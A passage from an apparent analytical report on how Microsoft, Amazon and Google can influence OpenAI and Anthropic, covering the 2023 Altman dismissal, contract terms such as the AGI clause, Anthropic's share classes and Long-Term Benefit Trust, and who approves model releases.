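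Murati was repeating what Altman said Microsoft had told him, and Altman had his own reasons to want a sales target. But she took notes at the time, and the company acted on the goal. This is good evidence that a prospective investment influenced where OpenAI put its effort, though not that it changed a safety test or a release date.

In January 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman to ask when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT. Altman said he hoped to be ready by the end of the month and asked whether Nadella had a preference. Nadella replied that sooner was best. OpenAI launched the paid version on 1 February, about when Altman had already planned, so Nadella's answer probably changed little.

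Two OpenAI directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that they learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on social media. McCauley called it "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board's knowledge. Altman described the launch as a research preview built on existing technology, and said the board had discussed a chat product for months. The nonprofit's board had formal authority over the company, but management didn't tell it the release date.

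### Five days in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a director, and he resigned from the company that day. Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, warned Nadella 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, had no say in the decision.

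On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers drew up papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. On Sunday OpenAI's board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Altman would lead a new research laboratory at Microsoft. On Monday a large majority of OpenAI's staff signed a petition threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft confirmed on Tuesday morning that it would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

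Altman spent much of Tuesday texting with Microsoft's executives about a new board. GeekWire's *‘Strong, strong no’* describes an unredacted copy of the messages, in which the executives opposed Diane Greene, a former head of Google Cloud, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. Nadella testified that he objected because both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board four months later.

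Smith also argued that appointing Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, was too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers anyway and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a board of Summers, Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo. Only D'Angelo had served on the old board. Altman regained his board seat in 2024.

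The Competition and Markets Authority, which read internal documents from both companies, concluded that Microsoft's role in choosing OpenAI's board was not decisive. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. GeekWire describes Microsoft's role as close to a "shadow veto", but the Summers appointment is evidence against this.

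Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his candidates for OpenAI's board had a background in safety. Nadella said that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that he wanted directors mature enough to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Toner and McCauley, who had complained that they heard too little about releases, left the board.

### What brought Altman back

Microsoft's most powerful tool that week was its offer to hire OpenAI's employees. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring them at roughly $25 billion, including replacing the shares they would forfeit. *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026) gives a figure of up to $29 billion from Nadella's trial testimony. Without such an offer, many employees would have had to give up a fortune to carry out their threat to leave.

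A researcher who leaves a frontier developer normally loses access to its chips and models. But Microsoft owned the machines on which OpenAI trained its models and had a licence to much of its technology, so OpenAI's staff could have resumed their work sooner there than at a new company. Hart and Moore's theory that an owner's power comes from being able to exclude people from an asset helps explain why the board's position was so weak.

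Microsoft doesn't seem to have threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, published that Sunday, Nadella (2023) said that Microsoft remained committed to the partnership. The messages released in court concern jobs and board seats, although a customer with only one cloud provider would know it depends on that provider without being threatened.

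The staff had begun to revolt before Microsoft made an offer. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign. If Microsoft had hired only Altman, Brockman and a few researchers, the board could have kept OpenAI running under Shear. If the staff had signed the petition without an offer from Microsoft, some would probably have gone to Google or to a new company of Altman's, but they would have moved more slowly and lost more by leaving.

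The petition therefore looks more necessary to Altman's return than the job offer, though the offer made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. The UK authority similarly called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver", but added that the board might not have reinstated Altman without Microsoft's active support.

The board's own choices also mattered. It gave Murati less than a day to prepare and never gave Nadella a specific reason for the dismissal. It also had other options. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, said in a deposition that Anthropic at first expressed "excitement" about a merger with OpenAI, according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. The directors could legally have refused to reinstate Altman at any point. In return for reinstating him, they got a seat for D'Angelo,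 an investigation into the dismissal and a board without Altman on it.

According to Atkins, Nadella denied at trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. But Jones (2023) reported in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing* that Nadella signaled during the crisis that Microsoft would take a larger part in OpenAI's governance. Microsoft received only a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up after about seven months.

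### First refusal replaces exclusivity

OpenAI's need for chips grew faster than the 2023 contract had allowed for, so the companies had to sign further agreements for computing power. The UK authority found that control over computing power gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure" on OpenAI. It also found that Microsoft had limited OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies on other clouds, though the published decision redacts how.

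OpenAI changed its account to the authority during the inquiry. It first said that Microsoft could not materially influence its policy. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs", and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. By then OpenAI was preparing a restructuring that needed Microsoft's consent, which gave it a reason to stress its dependence. Microsoft had a reason to play down its influence, yet it conceded that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

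The examples the authority could publish concern business deals. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. A deal to put ChatGPT on Apple's devices went ahead, and Microsoft apparently accepted it.

In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI replaced Microsoft's exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft declined to supply. Microsoft also let OpenAI build extra capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. OpenAI used this permission for Stargate, a data-centre venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX that planned to spend $100 billion initially.

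OpenAI could therefore train new models without waiting for Microsoft to build data centers. Selling them depended on Microsoft for longer, because OpenAI still had to serve API customers from Azure.

### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's licence under the earlier agreements did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Microsoft to Get 27% of OpenAI, Access to AI Models Until 2032*, a news report from October 2025, describes AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically useful tasks, but there is no agreed test for it. Only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, and a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's future models.

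The AGI clause allowed OpenAI's nonprofit to withhold from Microsoft a system it considered too powerful. But declaring AGI would also have freed OpenAI from sharing its best technology, so Microsoft would have had good reason to suspect the board's motives and challenge the declaration in court. Microsoft could lose much of what it had paid for in one vote by a board on which it had no seat.

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI still declares when it has reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts must verify the declaration. The announcement doesn't say who chooses the experts or what standard they apply. It lists what Microsoft would lose, and the April 2026 amendment shortened that list.

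| Microsoft's right | If the panel verified AGI under the October 2025 terms | Under the April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models and products | Continues through 2032 | Continues through 2032 |
| Use of confidential research methods | Ends at once, or after 2030 if that comes first | No change announced |
| Exclusive licence and exclusive API sales | End | Already ended |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Ends, with payments spread over a longer period | Continues through 2030, up to the cap |

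Suppose OpenAI owed Microsoft $8 billion a year under the October terms. If the panel had verified an AGI declaration in 2027 instead of 2029, OpenAI would have saved about $16 billion. Under the April terms, the earlier declaration would save nothing, because the payments no longer depend on technical progress. That change removed a financial reason for OpenAI to declare AGI early and for Microsoft to dispute the declaration. At most, a declaration might still end Microsoft's access to research methods.

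The change also took a safety power away from OpenAI's nonprofit. Since October 2025, Microsoft's licence has included models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", so the board can no longer keep those models from Microsoft by declaring AGI. Nobody has explained publicly who decides which guardrails are appropriate. The board never tried to use the old power, which might have been hard to use, but no announced term replaced it.

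### The 2025 restructuring talks

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to replace its capped-profit company with a public benefit corporation that could issue ordinary shares. Microsoft had no board seat and, as its executive Michael Wetter put it, "zero voting rights". But Wetter also testified that Microsoft's 2019 approval rights covered this change. A funding round led by SoftBank depended on completing the restructuring by the end of 2025, so Microsoft could have blocked both the restructuring and the funding.

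Microsoft and OpenAI argued about what OpenAI was worth. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated $353 billion. The gap probably reflects each side's interest in the conversion, since a lower valuation would give Microsoft a larger share. For example, if Microsoft's old claim on capped profits was worth a hypothetical $60 billion, it would have justified 40 per cent of a $150 billion company but only 17 per cent of a $353 billion one. They settled on 32.5 per cent, which new investment diluted to about 27 per cent. That stake was worth about $135 billion when the deal closed on 28 October.

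Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and let OpenAI develop some products with other companies. It also accepted that its licence would not cover OpenAI's consumer hardware. In exchange, it received shares without a cap on returns, a licence that would continue after AGI was achieved, and OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

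Microsoft could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring, but it gave up some of its existing rights instead, partly because blocking the deal would have hurt Microsoft too. If a failed restructuring had cut OpenAI's value by $100 billion, Microsoft's own stake would have lost about a third of that. Its right of first refusal was also worth less because it could not build computing capacity fast enough. Nadella testified that Microsoft couldn't build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams.

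Microsoft may still have used the veto to bargain over other matters. OpenAI told the UK authority in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the planned restructuring to gain influence on a separate issue. The published decision doesn't identify the right or the issue. The authority called the right an ordinary investor protection, but thought the way Microsoft may have used it was consistent with a high degree of influence.

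OpenAI announced that under the new terms it was "now able to release open weight models" that met certain capability criteria. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the developer cannot recall it if it proves dangerous. The word "now" suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases. But OpenAI had published two open-weight models that August, so Microsoft either agreed to them or had a narrower right than the announcement implies. If the restriction existed, it is the clearest known case of Microsoft's contract limiting how OpenAI could release a model, and it would have stopped a type of release that many safety researchers consider risky.

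### Who appoints the directors

In the restructuring, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns a minority of the shares but has special voting rights that let it appoint and remove the company's directors. Microsoft's larger economic stake therefore doesn't let it choose the board. The Foundation has no shareholders, and Microsoft had no membership rights in the nonprofit before the change.

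News reports disagree about whether the Foundation still controls the company under this arrangement. Mohamed (2025), in *Ahead of AGI, Microsoft and OpenAI Redefine Their Partnership*, writes that it does, while GeekWire calls the Foundation a minority shareholder in a company "it had once controlled". Mohamed's description fits the appointment rights better, because a shareholder can control a board without owning a majority of the shares.

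Whether the Foundation supervises the company independently is harder to judge. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sit on the company's board (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). The exception is Zico Kolter, who heads the safety committee. Replacing the company's board would therefore require most of the Foundation's directors to vote to remove themselves.

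Nadella also acknowledged at trial that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, though he may not have been well placed to know. A board without its own staff must rely on the company's managers for information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this reliance gives managers real authority. Microsoft gains little from this directly, though it deals with those managers regularly.

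### Amazon and the other clouds

Six days after the restructuring closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with AWS. It had already arranged to run some services on Google's cloud. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and AWS became the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. Microsoft objected but didn't sue, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). Two months later Microsoft agreed to an amendment that let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud.

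Foley sees the amendment as Microsoft's approval of what was already happening. Microsoft might have enforced the old terms with a lawsuit, but it would have been suing one of its largest customers, a company in which it was also a major shareholder. Microsoft had also begun to rely less on OpenAI by using Anthropic's models.

Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July and held roughly 5 per cent of OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon paid almost four times what Microsoft had invested by 2023, for less than a fifth of Microsoft's percentage stake in October 2025. Neither Insider Monkey nor Foley mentions a board seat or a veto for Amazon. OpenAI had far more bargaining power in 2026 than when a single investor supplied 85 per cent of its partners' money.

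A second large provider makes it harder for Microsoft to slow a training run by withholding chips, but OpenAI still depends on Microsoft. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45 per cent of the $625 billion in cloud orders that Microsoft had yet to fulfil in early 2026, or about $281 billion. OpenAI used to depend on Microsoft because it couldn't buy computing power elsewhere, and now it also has to earn enough to pay for its orders from several companies.

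### What Microsoft still holds

The April 2026 amendment left Microsoft with its stake in OpenAI, the Azure contracts and a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030. The Information reported that the revenue payments would be capped at $38 billion, according to GeekWire. If OpenAI is likely to reach that cap before 2030 anyway, delaying a model by three months would postpone some of Microsoft's payments but not reduce the total. In that case, the cap weakens one of Microsoft's financial reasons to want an early release, though it has others as a shareholder and a seller of OpenAI's models.

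OpenAI's products must also ship first on Azure, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft is unable to support the product and also decides not to. If OpenAI finished testing a model on Monday but Azure wouldn't be ready to run it for two weeks, Microsoft might therefore be able to hold up the launch on other clouds, though the full contract may set a deadline. Like the parity term in the early deals, the Azure-first requirement cannot force a release.

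Microsoft's licence could matter more if OpenAI wanted to restrict a model it had already released. The licence runs through 2032 and, under the October 2025 terms, covers model weights, the files of numbers a company needs to run a model on its own machines. Neither company has announced that OpenAI has the right to make Microsoft withdraw a model that proves dangerous.

Microsoft's rights also include access to some models that OpenAI decides not to release, on conditions that neither company has disclosed. The October terms define research IP to include models intended only for research or internal use, and Microsoft keeps its rights to this IP until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first. The April announcement doesn't mention any change to these rights.

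## What control did Amazon and Google gain at Anthropic?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but they elect none of its seven directors and have no vote on ordinary matters. Their shares also don't give them a veto over major corporate decisions or the right to appoint a director, both of which Microsoft gained through its early agreements with OpenAI. Any influence Amazon and Google have must come from contracts, computing capacity or their role in selling Claude.

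Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its final prospectus puts Amazon's holding at 14.6 per cent and Google's at 13.4 per cent, according to *Amazon and Google will own 28% of Anthropic after its IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both holdings fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points when the sale closed on 20 November, because the banks running it had used their option to buy 147 million extra shares (Anthropic, 2026).

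### Five classes of share

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which split up the economic and control rights that normally come with a share. In the table, "general votes" are votes on matters that go to shareholders as a whole.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but together only 49.9 per cent of general votes |
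| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires one |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Certain limited matters |

Amazon has about 1.94 billion shares in Anthropic, and Google has about 1.77 billion. In October, the seven founders each owned roughly 240 million Class A shares, or 1.7 billion in total (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google therefore each have a slightly larger claim on Anthropic's profits than all the founders combined. But the founders have a majority of the general votes through a single share that pays them nothing.

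In general votes, shareholders elect the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Because the Class F share has 50.1 per cent of these votes, Anthropic warned investors that Class A holders generally could not affect the result "regardless of how they vote". The one exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share. Its votes then follow the split among Class A holders, so a 60–40 split among them would decide the result.

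Founders of technology companies often keep extra votes. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's arrangement is more unusual because a separate trust elects most of the board, and because its largest outside investors have no votes.

### Amazon's notes and the 12 per cent limit

Amazon made its 2023 and 2024 investments through convertible notes. The notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). At $5.05, a $1 million note becomes about 198,000 shares, worth $16.4 million at the $83 offer price.

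Amazon had converted only some of its notes into shares when Anthropic listed. Converting the rest would raise its holding to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6 per cent of the company. But Amazon may convert notes only while its stake stays at or below 12 per cent.

Amazon can hold 14.6 per cent despite this limit, probably because the limit applies to converting notes, not to owning shares. Amazon also bought preferred stock, including $10 billion of it in the second quarter of 2026, and preferred stock usually becomes common stock when a company lists. If Amazon converted notes until it owned 12 per cent, then received another 3 per cent for its preferred stock, it would own 15 per cent without having broken the limit. It couldn't convert more notes until its stake fell below 12 per cent. The contract may also calculate the percentage differently from the prospectus. For instance, if the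 contract counts shares that employees have yet to receive, the total is larger and Amazon's percentage is smaller.

Lichtenberg writes that Amazon chose not to waive the limit on its stake for the listing. If Amazon can waive the limit, it gives Anthropic little protection against a larger Amazon stake. The limit may instead exist for Amazon's benefit, since a company can have regulatory or accounting reasons to keep a holding small.

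The remaining notes are worth about $128 billion as shares, but they would add little to Amazon's control. Amazon's existing shares are all Class N, which carry no general votes. If the remaining notes also convert into Class N, Amazon's stake would rise from 14.6 to 23.6 per cent, but it would still have no general votes. Until the notes convert, Amazon is a lender and would gain power if Anthropic defaulted. Default is very unlikely while Anthropic has the roughly $117 billion it expects to keep from the listing and the accompanying private share sale.

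### What happens when a partner sells

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Amazon therefore can't gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary. A pension fund that buys them gets one vote per share, like any other public investor. The conversion helps Amazon and Google sell at the market price, because the buyer gets voting shares.

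The buyer's new votes dilute those of other Class A holders but leave the founders' 50.1 per cent of the general votes unchanged. Suppose there are 8 billion Class A shares and Amazon sells 1 billion Class N shares to the public. The resulting 9 billion Class A shares still have 49.9 per cent of the general votes between them, so each of the original shares loses a ninth of its voting weight.

Amazon or Google might also buy Class A shares on the stock market, if their agreements with Anthropic allow it. But a buyer of every Class A share would still have a minority of the general votes.

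### The votes that Class N keeps

Class N holders keep the class vote that Delaware law guarantees them. If Anthropic proposed to pay Class N half the dividend of Class A, it would need the consent of a majority of Class N. Holding back a model for six months would not trigger such a vote, however much it cost the shareholders, because it would not change any share's legal rights.

Amazon and Google would dominate a Class N vote because together they hold about 3.7 billion Class N shares. The other companies in the private sale bought about 190 million, and Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. If these were the only holders, Amazon and Google would have about 78 per cent of the class. Earlier investments by Microsoft and Nvidia may reduce that figure, though probably not below half.

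On the same rough count, Amazon has about 41 per cent of Class N and would have about 55 per cent if it converted all its notes. It could then block a change to the class's rights without Google's help. This veto is the only extra legal power the notes could give Amazon through the share structure. It would protect Amazon's investment but give it no say over models.

### Google's remaining instalments

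Google's main financial leverage over Anthropic has been money it had promised but not yet paid. Fortune reported that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April 2026, $30 billion of it conditional on milestones. By the end of November, only $10 billion remained unpaid.

| Stage | Google paid | Left of the April commitment |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $10 billion | $30 billion |
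| Between April and the listing | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| Private share sale, 20 November | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The first and last rows come from published accounts. The middle row is an inference from Google's total investment of about $23 billion before the listing and the $20 billion then still available (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

The private sale gave Anthropic $10 billion that it would otherwise have had to earn by meeting Google's conditions. Anthropic could still lose the last $10 billion if a model delay made it miss a revenue target. But that is less than a tenth of what Anthropic expects to keep from its share sales in November, so Google's milestones now put much less pressure on a release decision than they did in April.

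Amazon's later payments depend on milestones for computing capacity. A delayed release would not by itself cause Anthropic to miss one, although a delayed data centre might.

Google has also agreed to a 15 per cent cap on its stake, Fortune reported, though such a cap does not limit how much Google can lend Anthropic. Its agreement for the November purchase provided for the cap. If the full $10 billion of stock would have taken Google over a contractual ownership threshold, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note, according to EconoTimes.

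### What Anthropic published and what it blacked out

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its first public filing in October. They include an investors' rights agreement, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and the trust and founder agreements. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the revenue targets tied to Google's funding, the capacity units tied to Amazon's, chip prices and several conversion prices. Anthropic disclosed more about Amazon's conversion prices in November.

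US securities rules let a company omit contract terms only if it treats them as private or confidential and they are not "material" (important to investors). A right for Google to approve Anthropic's model releases would probably be material, so the blacked-out passages in these agreements are unlikely to contain one.

This reasoning applies only to contracts that Anthropic filed. Rijo's list of the October exhibits includes a chip lease and two office leases, but no general cloud contract with Amazon or Google and no agreement on reselling Claude. Cloud and resale contracts are the most likely to contain a parity term on launch dates, like the one FTC staff found in at least one early partnership.

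The supplier rights Zinner describes cover when Anthropic can draw on financing, which deliveries unlock payments and what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay rent. He points out that having these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Other investors used to have a formal role in some decisions. An earlier charter required certain matters, listed in a confidential agreement, to be approved by either 61 per cent of the directors or the director elected by holders of voting preferred stock. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic had dropped this rule by September 2026. Preferred shareholders also lost their seat with the listing, since the general vote now fills all three seats outside the Trust's control.

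Amazon and Google learn a good deal about Anthropic without any investor's right to information. Many customers buy Claude through their Amazon or Google cloud accounts, and Anthropic says in its prospectus that this gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". It also warns that they may learn things about its operations that help them compete with it. An investor with no cloud business would have to rely on Anthropic's published accounts.

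### How the Trust chooses directors

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate legal body, to keep the company to its public purpose. Anthropic describes the trust as having five "financially disinterested" members, but it had four at the time of the listing. The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

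Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote but must first notify the board's nominating committee. Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL. She can therefore argue against a candidate before the vote, though the notice requirement does not give her committee a veto.

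The Trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026, which gives it an indirect way to stop a model release. If the trustees believe management is about to release a dangerous model, they can ask the four directors to oppose the release and replace any who refuse. Those four could then outvote the other three and delay the model or, in the extreme case, dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's own release procedure operates well before that point.

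Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. The September charter that loops analysed suggests how it could do so. Anthropic had to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, and the Trust could then try to prevent them through its directors.

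The Trust's majority has been less secure in practice. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and by early October it had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the September charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie, so he and the other two shareholder-elected directors could have prevailed over the Trust's three. Zinner also notes that one of the Trust's four seats requires additional approval. If the trustees can't get it, they may again have chosen only three directors.

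Unlike most OpenAI Foundation directors, the trustees don't sit on the company board they help choose, so they can replace a director without losing a seat themselves. But they have other jobs and depend on Anthropic for much of what they know about its models. Under Aghion and Tirole's model, management would therefore have much of the real authority.

Mowshowitz also criticizes the Trust because it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this. They have experience in public health, national security, central banking and physics, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may still be good at choosing directors who have AI safety experience or will listen to people who do.

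### Can stockholders override the Trust?

Critics have long doubted that the Trust could do anything Anthropic's stockholders opposed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by lawyers who helped design the Trust, explained how its rules could change. One way was a "failsafe" that let a large enough supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had reason to want such a provision, because trustees who choose their own successors might make serious mistakes that nobody else could correct.

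*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a supermajority of stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate the Trust", and that Anthropic had not published the details. If the required supermajority was 60 per cent and a few companies held most of the eligible shares, the Trust would last only as long as those companies allowed it to. If it was 95 per cent, almost any dissenting investor could block an attempt to end the Trust. Without the details, readers could not tell which case better described Amazon and Google's power over the Trust.

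The criticism was still being made in June 2026, when Fortune (2026) described a paper that favored Anthropic's structure over OpenAI's but noted that the investors could end Anthropic's by a supermajority vote. Fortune called this power a "kill switch".

Anthropic has since answered part of the criticism. In early October, loops found no provision in the charter that let shareholders override the Trust. The charter required the Trust's consent, as well as supermajorities of several classes, to convert the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares. He concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was still confidential, and urged Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic included the agreement among its exhibits less than three weeks later.

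The new share structure also makes an override by Amazon and Google much less plausible, because they have no general votes. If an override needed, for example, 75 per cent of those votes, the Class A holders could not abolish the Trust on their own, since together they have only 49.9 per cent. The founders would need the support of only half of the Class A votes.

Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' part of this power probably comes from Class E stock, which exists for votes on a few matters and which staff lose if they join a competitor. On his reading, the 2026 structure protects the Trust from outside investors but not from insiders. The founders include Anthropic's chief executive and president, who are part of the management that the Trust is supposed to be able to overrule.

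Employees might check the founders by refusing to help weaken the Trust, since many people join Anthropic because they care about safety. But they also own valuable shares, and in a dispute they may side with leaders they know over trustees they have never met. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could help the founders defeat the Trust by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave for Microsoft to bring Altman back.

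Stockholders may also have a power that does not depend on votes. A trust created for a purpose has no beneficiary who can sue if the trustees ignore its terms, so someone else must be able to enforce them. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic could do so, as could groups of stockholders who had owned enough of its equity for long enough. If that rule still applies and counts non-voting shares, Amazon and Google might qualify. They could then ask a court to make the trustees follow the trust agreement, a much narrower power than changing it.

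### The founders' protection

The Class F share protects the founders from their investors, however the founders use that protection. While Anthropic was preparing the new stock, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the stock was meant to insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company asked its existing shareholders to approve the change.

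If the founders paused a model for six months and Anthropic's share price halved, the pause could continue because other shareholders could not outvote the founders' 50.1 per cent to replace the three directors elected by general vote. The founders could use the same majority to defeat a proposal for stricter testing from pension funds that thought Anthropic was releasing models too quickly. The structure is good for safety only if the founders' judgement is better than other shareholders', or if the Trust corrects the founders when it is not.

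The founders can keep these votes after giving away most of their wealth. Each has pledged to donate 80 per cent of their Anthropic shares, and the Class F share would keep its 50.1 per cent even if they gave away 98 per cent. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities under agreements that Rijo describes as irrevocable. Donating shares gives a founder less financial reason to hurry a release, which is an argument for separating votes from wealth. But it also means the people with the most votes could eventually lose very little money from a bad business decision.

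The Class F share disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Class A holders would then control the general vote, and any shares that Amazon and Google had sold to the public would count in it. The board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so a hostile investor could not replace all the directors outside the Trust's control in a single year. The Trust would still elect a majority of the board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on, so the choice of trustees could matter more in ten years than it does now.

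### Investors that are also distributors and competitors

Anthropic's prospectus contains some of the strongest evidence that votes don't fully measure influence. The company writes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies use a prospectus to list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are better evidence of where Anthropic is vulnerable than of anything its partners have done.

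Cloud marketplaces brought in about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Their owners take a fee on each sale and also sell their own models, Gemini at Google and Nova at Amazon. Anthropic warns that cloud companies may prioritise themselves or other customers for computing capacity, "including competitors in which they have invested". Amazon owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a shortage, it would have to divide its chips between those two developers and its own AI teams, while Anthropic owes it minimum payments over many years.

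Lina Khan, the former FTC chair, told the news site Axios in November that Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Her concern applies even if neither company has a vote, because a cloud company could favour its own model in its marketplace, or use what it learns from Claude's sales to set its own prices, without approval from Anthropic's board.

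Their shares give Amazon and Google a financial reason not to harm Anthropic. Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price, so if it harmed Anthropic enough to cut the company's value by a tenth, it would lose about $16 billion on its shares. It would also lose marketplace fees and put a large cloud contract at risk. Favouring its own Nova models would have to bring in more than that to be worthwhile. But if Anthropic wanted to hold back a model for safety reasons, the delay could reduce the value of Amazon's shares, its marketplace fees and its cloud sales. Amazon would then have reasons to press for an early release, though it would still have no vote with which to demand one.

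## Who can approve, delay or stop a release?

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, senior executives decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and neither company's published procedure gives a cloud provider a role in that decision. If Amazon wanted Anthropic to release a model sooner, it would have to persuade Anthropic's executives. A provider has more power over a model it can run itself under a licence, and over what it sells in its own marketplace.

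### From internal testing to public access

A model passes through several stages before the public can use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three. Researchers first work with the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate it from outside systems. Employees then use it internally, while the company tests its behaviour and monitors it closely. Outside customers get it last, with added protections against misuse. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

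The table shows who makes the formal decisions under the policies in force in late 2026.

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal leaders, makes a recommendation | Internal experts draft a Risk Report |
| Approve | OpenAI's leadership | The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer |
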